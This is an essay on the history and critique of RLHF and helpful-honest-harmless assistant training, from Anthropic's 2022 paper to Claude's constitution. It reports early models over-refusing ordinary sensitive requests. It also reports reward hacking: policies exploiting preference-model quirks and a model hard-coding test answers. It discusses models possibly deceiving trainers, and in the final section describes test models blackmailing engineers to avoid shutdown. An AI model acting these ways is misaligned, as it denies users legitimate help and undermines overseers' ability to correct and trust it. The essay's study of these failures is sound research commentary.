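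Training on mixed data largely solved the problem, especially for large models. When the team gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight in training, the smallest model lost 7.4 percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness and the largest lost only 1.5. The team suggest that a large preference model can first identify the type of request and then apply the right standard.

The policies were more troublesome. Many early ones gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the harmlessness data. Workers picked the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from there, so after the first turn the data contained almost no examples of a good reply to a bad request. The preference model learned which responses to avoid, and a policy could avoid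 all of them by flatly refusing. Refusing is also far easier to learn than being useful, so the policies became over-trained on harmlessness while they still had much to learn about helpfulness.

The team wanted a model, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator", that would explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the person out of it. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts made the policies less evasive but didn't teach them to negotiate. The team planned to have workers pick the best response in future, though some workers in an early trial got confused when they had to provoke the model and reward its good behaviour at the same time.

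They also tried using a filter to decide which requests the model should answer, though it couldn't help with the content of the answers. The filter flags requests whose internal representation in the model is far from that of ordinary requests. Given one harmful and one ordinary request, the best version ranked the harmful one as more unusual about 85% of the time with no harmful examples to learn from, and about 94% of the time with ten.

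### Over-optimisation

If a policy can raise its score without getting better, it will learn to do so with enough training. People can check for this directly by comparing versions of the policy from different points in training, but that is slow and expensive. As a cheaper check, the team split the static dataset in half, trained a separate preference model on each half, trained policies against the first model, and scored them with both.

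The two scores rose together until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first preference model gave higher scores than the second, because the policy had begun to exploit quirks of the model used to reward it. Larger preference models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

The test can miss failures common to both preference models, which shared their pretraining and pool of crowdworkers, among other things. If both give too high a score to confident answers with invented web links, their scores will agree while the policy gets worse. Crowdworkers found that the online models improved a good deal during training, but much less than the preference scores predicted. A significant part of this gap came from differences between the workers' conversations and the training prompts, rather than from over-optimisation.

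### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

In all their runs, the team found that for much of training the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Their explanation takes two steps. The divergence is zero when the policy hasn't changed and can't go below zero, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change. The reward grows in direct proportion to the change, because no one had optimised the starting model for reward and it has no reason to sit at a peak. Put together,

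reward gain ∝ √D_KL

For example, suppose a model gives two responses equal probability, and one scores one point higher than the other. Raising the better one's probability to 55% adds 0.05 to the average reward, at a divergence of about 0.005. Raising it to 60% instead doubles the gain to 0.10 but quadruples the divergence to about 0.020.

The argument holds only for small changes, so the team inferred from the fit that most of the training stays in the region where changes are small. They speculated that in this region RLHF may be concentrating the model on things it could already do, not teaching it new skills. They also guessed that the relation might be an upper limit on the reward available at a given divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved such a limit for cases where very high rewards are about as rare as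 in a bell curve. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derived the exact maximum, which depends on the divergence measured in both directions and matches the square-root rule only while changes are small.

### Alignment "on the surface"

Bai and colleagues worried that their methods might make models aligned only "on the surface", leaving harmful tendencies to appear in subtler situations. They had some evidence for this, since RLHF made the models write more positively about every racial and religious group they tested, but the models' associations between occupations and gender closely followed those of the underlying language model. They had also measured only average behaviour, and named studying worst-case behaviour as an obvious next step.

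Human judgement is another limit. In one comparison with professional writers, the model gave an etymology of "gaol" with small mistakes that most readers would miss without a reference book. People don't penalise errors they miss, and they may reward whatever sounds most convincing. The team therefore doubted that human feedback was the right way to teach honesty, although their large models did improve on TruthfulQA.

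### InstructGPT and LaMDA

OpenAI and Google published similar work within a few months. Amanda Askell, by then at Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (Ouyang and colleagues), which adopted the helpful, honest and harmless criteria from the 2021 Anthropic paper. Google's *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of conversational models trained without reinforcement learning.

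| | Bai and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Thoppilan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 52 billion parameters | 175 billion | 137 billion |
| Human input | Choices between two responses | Model answers written by people, then rankings of 4 to 9 responses | Yes, no or maybe ratings of single responses |
| What does the scoring | A preference model of up to 52 billion parameters | A preference model of 6 billion | The conversational model itself |
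| Training | PPO from a context-distilled model | Imitation of the written answers, then PPO | Supervised fine-tuning only |
| Harmful requests | Separate data from attacks on the model | Helpfulness takes priority in training | Safety ratings, including of replies to attacks |

Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training because the alternative required design decisions they weren't ready to make. But they asked the people judging the finished models to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Predictably, InstructGPT produced much more toxic text than GPT-3, the model it was built from, when told to be toxic. Anthropic similarly found that its own purely helpful models were far easier to misuse.

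OpenAI's results on the alignment tax differed from Anthropic's. RLHF made OpenAI's models worse on several standard tests, including HellaSwag, on which Anthropic's large models improved. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which worked better than a stronger KL penalty, but their models still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. They don't describe the tax as a problem of small models. The teams used different starting models, data and test formats, so the difference doesn't refute Anthropic's result, but it is a reason not to assume that every large model can go through RLHF without getting worse at other tasks.

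While answering, LaMDA does much of what the other two do in training. It writes several replies, discards those it rates as unsafe, and picks from the rest the one it rates most sensible, specific and interesting. Thoppilan and colleagues also trained it to use a search tool before making factual claims, and known sources then supported 73% of its replies that made such claims. The Anthropic model had no way to look anything up.

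Bai and colleagues ran their model on example prompts from both papers. When asked how to poison a girlfriend, LaMDA had answered "Don't poison her. What's the problem?" Anthropic's model apologised and said that, as an automated assistant, it couldn't provide that information. LaMDA's reply is closer to how a hostage negotiator would respond, which is what the Anthropic team were hoping for. LaMDA did less well with a user who felt depressed. It suggested a stand-up comedy show, while Anthropic's model recommended professional help.

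### The case for publishing the data

Bai and colleagues released their helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised the harmlessness data later. Anthropic's public repository later included both, as pairs of texts marked "chosen" and "rejected". In August 2026 AIKosh, an Indian government data portal, still listed the collection under the permissive MIT licence on its page *Anthropic HH-RLHF*.

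The team wanted it to become normal for companies to share alignment data. They argued that mistakes will do more harm as AI systems grow more powerful, and that outside researchers can't check a company's safety claims if the company releases none of the material they would need. Companies sometimes say they can't share such data because it comes from their users. The team proposed collecting alignment data separately from commercial data, so that privacy wouldn't prevent sharing and companies wouldn't come to treat the data as a competitive advantage.

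They also suggested that an independent organisation with legal, ethical and cultural expertise could build a high-quality set of comparisons and give more of society a say in it. One reason someone might want this is that the judgements of good behaviour in their own dataset came from a small group of American crowdworkers whom Anthropic had picked for their writing.

They granted that language models can do harm but saw no similar reason not to release alignment data. This is hard to reconcile with their warning elsewhere in the paper that anyone who can train a harmless model can "flip the sign" and train a harmful one. The data would help with that, because it includes tens of thousands of comparisons showing which of two responses is worse.

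## How the papers were tested and criticised, 2022–2026

### First reactions

An early post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment, praised Askell and colleagues and highlighted their finding that harmlessness scores improved with model size even though the prompt contains no refusals. The poster took this as a sign that the models were generalising to other human values rather than just learning the format of the conversations. The post also offered TruthfulQA as a possible case of an alignment technique fixing an alignment failure. That example has held up less well, because the corrected improvement was slight.

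Results from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, agreed with those of the toxicity tests. Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* covered them in July 2022. DeepMind had trained a family of models called Gopher, the largest with 280 billion parameters, and the larger ones replied more toxically to toxic messages. When a prompt asked for respectful, polite and inclusive replies, the larger models were slightly less toxic than the smaller ones. The researchers suggested that a larger model is better at imitating a rude user but also better at taking the prompt into account. That could explain Anthropic's toxicity results too, without assuming that larger models have a better grasp of human values. DeepMind also fine-tuned a version on 5 billion tokens of dialogue, but human raters did not prefer it to the prompted version.

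Another study in the newsletter, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, bears on over-optimisation. Researchers gave agents in four simulated environments a total of nine rewards that only approximated the researchers' goals, then made the agents better at pursuing those rewards, for instance by enlarging their neural networks. Agents exploited the gap between reward and goal in five of the nine cases, and in four of those a moderate increase in ability produced a sudden jump in the bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues' square-root rule describes how the preference score rises, so it would not predict a sudden fall in real quality.

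The newsletter's reviewer objected that the bad behaviour was less surprising because the faulty rewards were obviously wrong. Shah replied that one of those rewards had been the environment's default, and that the researchers noticed the problem only after training large networks on it.

### Constitutional AI

In December 2022 Joseph and many colleagues described Constitutional AI, a method that changed how Anthropic taught models to be harmless. People still compare responses for helpfulness, but a language model judges harm, guided by a short list of written principles.

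Training has two stages. In the supervised stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The team fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each request, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. The team trains a preference model on those choices and on the human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds much as in the April 2022 paper.

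The rewritten answers provide good replies to harmful requests, which the April 2022 data lacked, and the resulting assistant explains its objections instead of dodging the question. However, the preference model inherits the judging model's mistakes, and whoever writes the principles has far more influence than any single crowdworker had.

### Did RLHF mainly speed up commercial AI?

Some people in AI safety had long argued that RLHF mostly made language models easier to sell. The charge became more pressing when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Christiano, one of the method's originators, answered it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023), explaining why he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and still stood behind the decision. He had done that work at OpenAI, where his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start instead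 of simulating it.

Christiano never thought RLHF would be enough. Judging the consequences of an action is hard, and a system might behave well until it is able to do serious harm. But he thought researchers could hardly make progress on those problems before someone had implemented the basic solution and seen how it failed. He also expected the engineering to carry over to several more ambitious proposals, because they too involve training AI systems on expensive human judgements. In one of these proposals, AI systems debate each other to help a person judge.

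As for speeding up AI, he argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, that imitation learning worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was worth money. He guessed that his work at OpenAI in those years had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought that holding back would make later progress more abrupt, since people would underestimate what AI could do and then suddenly find out.

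One commenter was baffled to read this just after ChatGPT's success. The commenter thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called it unreasonable to credit one product with that much. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free, convenient chatbot and because most people hadn't noticed how much the underlying models had improved.

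In the discussion under Christiano's post, the argument became more productive when the participants gave numbers. The commenter estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including large technology companies' internal spending. About half of that might vary from year to year, and about half of the variation might depend on which products took off. That leaves $50–125 billion, so attributing $10 billion to ChatGPT means crediting it with 8–20% of the investment that depends on products.

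Christiano had assumed a much smaller total. Against $200–500 billion, the claim was only that ChatGPT raised investment by 2–5%, which he readily accepted. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up progress towards human-level AI by one to four weeks. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because much of the new money would go directly towards human-level AI and more companies would join the race. The commenter credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which works out at four weeks or more for RLHF. These estimates rest on other guesses, but they narrowed the dispute from whether the effect was enormous to a disagreement over weeks or months.

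They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's appeal came from RLHF. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only text-davinci-003 had gone through reinforcement learning against a preference model, and the comparisons he had seen put it only modestly ahead. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on responses that people had rated highly. The difference between the models therefore reflects two ways of using human feedback, and doesn't measure the value of human feedback as a whole. The two models may also have differed in their pretraining.

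Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, then seemed to be a natural experiment. It became notorious in early 2023 for its aggressive replies, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Christiano's critic concluded that RLHF determined whether a company could sell a product. The best reply was that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since Sydney repeated itself a great deal and neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's LaMDA did, though both also lacked RLHF. One participant suggested a compromise that fits most of this evidence, which is that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but does more to prevent bad ones. That could still matter a lot commercially, because companies hold back products that might embarrass them.

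Anthropic was an awkward case for both sides. Christiano's critic said that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, but excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Excluding Anthropic is fair if the question is whether RLHF would have spread without the original group, but it also means that the April 2022 paper can't serve as evidence that the method was inevitable.

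Christiano thought the stronger case against his community's influence was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all. This criticism applies to Joseph's work far more directly than the complaint about RLHF does, and it is close to the objection Wiblin put to Joseph in 2024.

### Whether RLHF hides problems

Critics also worried that RLHF removes the symptoms of misalignment and leaves the cause. Christiano agreed that it can produce behaviour that only looks acceptable. But he expected RLHF to make realistic failures easier to study, because researchers can still train models without it, or deliberately give a model a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He also doubted that withholding RLHF would force companies to look for deeper solutions, since they had other quick fixes to try first.

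*Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a list of criticisms of the method, raises another objection. When a pretrained model works through a hard task in ordinary written language, people can check what it wrote. Reinforcement learning might teach it to solve such tasks without leaving that record. The April 2022 experiments offer little evidence either way, because they trained a conversational assistant on people's judgments of its replies, not on long chains of reasoning.

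A more sweeping criticism is that the approach can't work for very capable systems, in which case most of the benefits Christiano listed aren't real. He granted that this would be a powerful argument if true, but nearly all the reasons he had heard for it apply only to systems beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond. He considered it an open question whether a model would learn to deceive its trainers despite simple countermeasures. He thought the arguments made this plausible but couldn't justify 90% confidence over 50%.

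Later in 2023 Stephen Casper and colleagues published a long survey of RLHF's weaknesses. According to a summary titled *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, the method faces many problems that researchers in safety, ethics and human-computer interaction had pointed out for years. The survey also recommends that companies disclose more about how they use RLHF, so that outsiders can hold them accountable and follow progress on its problems. Bai and colleagues had also argued for openness, but mainly about data. Published comparisons show what people preferred, but reveal little about how a company's latest model learned from such preferences.

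### The dataset's second life

By November 2024, researchers had cited the paper that introduced Anthropic's comparisons more than 1,000 times, and developers had trained over 200 models on the data, according to Chehbouni and colleagues' audit *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024).

In their audit, Chehbouni and colleagues question treating "harmlessness" as a single training goal. Earlier researchers had developed separate ways of measuring and reducing stereotypes, toxic language and leaks of private information. A dataset of general harmlessness choices combines these problems, and Chehbouni and colleagues point out that, despite the data's popularity, it isn't clear how much less harmful it makes models.

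The April 2022 results give some support to this worry, since RLHF changed the models' tone about racial and religious groups but barely changed their gender associations. A harmlessness score alone would not have shown the difference. In the dataset's defence, its workers were trying to provoke any harm they could think of, and a list of separate problems drawn up in advance would probably have left some out. Bai and colleagues also collected the data to study a method, and had warned about the data's quality. Others built hundreds of models on it, though nobody had shown it was good enough for that use.

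### The assistant as a character

In June 2025 nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, published a different kind of criticism in *the void*, an essay of about 17,000 words. It traced the history of the helpful, honest and harmless assistant and argued that its inventors had left the character mostly blank.

A pretrained model continues a text partly by inferring what sort of person is writing it. The 2021 prompt had models continue the words of an AI assistant, but no such assistant existed yet, so the training text contained none to imitate. A few adjectives and sample conversations don't establish much about what an assistant would want or believe, and the model has to fill in the rest. Once real chatbots appeared, what people wrote about them entered the training data of later models. On this account, each generation learns what an AI assistant is like partly from what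 people said about the last one, including their predictions that AI would turn against them.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with nearly all of the essay but not with the worry about those predictions. Hubinger imagined a model that could take on either a good or a bad character. Writing about AI risk might shift the odds toward the bad one by a couple of bits. Each bit doubles the odds, so two bits would quadruple them. Hubinger argued that later training applies vastly more pressure and so decides which character the model takes on.

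Other replies to nostalgebraist questioned whether training pressure alone determines the result. Vivek Hebbar doubted that training works like an orderly updating of odds, while Jan Kulveit suggested that strong pressure might entrench the wrong thing, such as a character who has learned doublethink under constant surveillance. A commenter called janus gave the example of a model that has read about Sydney and starts behaving like it, and whose trainers penalise every mention of the name. The model may learn to hide what it knows, and the habit may spread to other subjects. Janus thought it would be better to teach the model to acknowledge Sydney and explain how it differs.

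Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, thought that giving models a more hopeful story would help only a little. Training sometimes rewards bad behaviour by accident, for example when a model passes a programming test by writing the expected answers into its code. A model that thinks of itself as good is then rewarded for acting badly. Marks favoured better oversight, and was also interested in telling models during training that such shortcuts are allowed, so that taking one doesn't change how they see their own character. His reply is probably the most practical, because he identifies a problem in training that can't be fixed by describing the assistant differently.

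The essay said little about solutions, but nostalgebraist sketched some in a later discussion of *the void*, arguing that Anthropic should stop training for HHH as something separate from character. On this view, a model's helpfulness and refusals should both follow from a well-developed character, and people who know the model should be able to predict them. A person who went around announcing that they had been brought up to be "harmless", nostalgebraist remarked, would make others worry about their parents.

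In the same discussion, one participant thought people outside Anthropic underrated how far Constitutional AI had already gone in this direction. Its written description can be much richer than three adjectives, and a model applying it judges more consistently than a crowd of workers. nostalgebraist agreed the method was basically right but wanted it to be the main or only stage.

Another participant defended the thin description, arguing that the criteria are sparse because AI companies feel entitled to remove obviously bad behaviour but much less entitled to decide what sort of person everyone should be talking to. This seems to me to understate what already happens, since a model acquires a character even when its developers don't specify one. But the objection does identify a real difficulty, because the 2021 paper left open whose interests an assistant should serve, and anyone who writes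 a full character has to answer more of that question.

### Current practice

Anthropic has moved towards the fuller description. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the company's intentions for the model's values and behaviour, and state that the document plays a crucial role in training. Its authors include Kaplan, who led both of the early projects, and several Claude models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that the company was moving from a simple list of rules towards teaching the model how to think, and was considering the possibility that Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status.

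The constitution is about 20,000 words long, more than four times the length of the 2021 prompt. Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law. Chris Leong had already remarked in reply to nostalgebraist that such documents leave less of a void than before.

A long document also gives outsiders more to test a model against. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an automated way to do this. One model writes prompts that test each statement in a company's published specification, a second answers them, and a third judges whether the answers comply. The main version uses the company's own model both to answer and to judge, because the aim is to check whether the company's products are consistent with its stated rules. A high score would therefore not show that the rules are good, and the model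 might pass its own answers where another judge would fail them.

Anthropic has kept the three criteria through these changes. *SpecEval* quotes Anthropic's statement that it trained its Claude 4 models, released in 2025, with a focus on being helpful, honest and harmless. Kaplan still lists those qualities among the aims of reinforcement learning, alongside science problems and code. Human comparisons make up a smaller part of that training than they did in April 2022, because a computer can check whether a program runs without a person having to compare versions.

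Claude 4 also showed that a model can behave well in conversation and still act harmfully in other situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's 2025 tests put models from across the industry into fictional ethical dilemmas, and that some took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic found this kind of misbehaviour among the problems in Claude 4, then its leading model family, when it assessed the models' alignment during training. The dilemmas were artificial, and a model may act differently when it suspects a test. Still, Bai and colleagues' worry about alignment "on the surface" closely fits an assistant that is polite to nearly everyone but will blackmail an engineer in certain circumstances.
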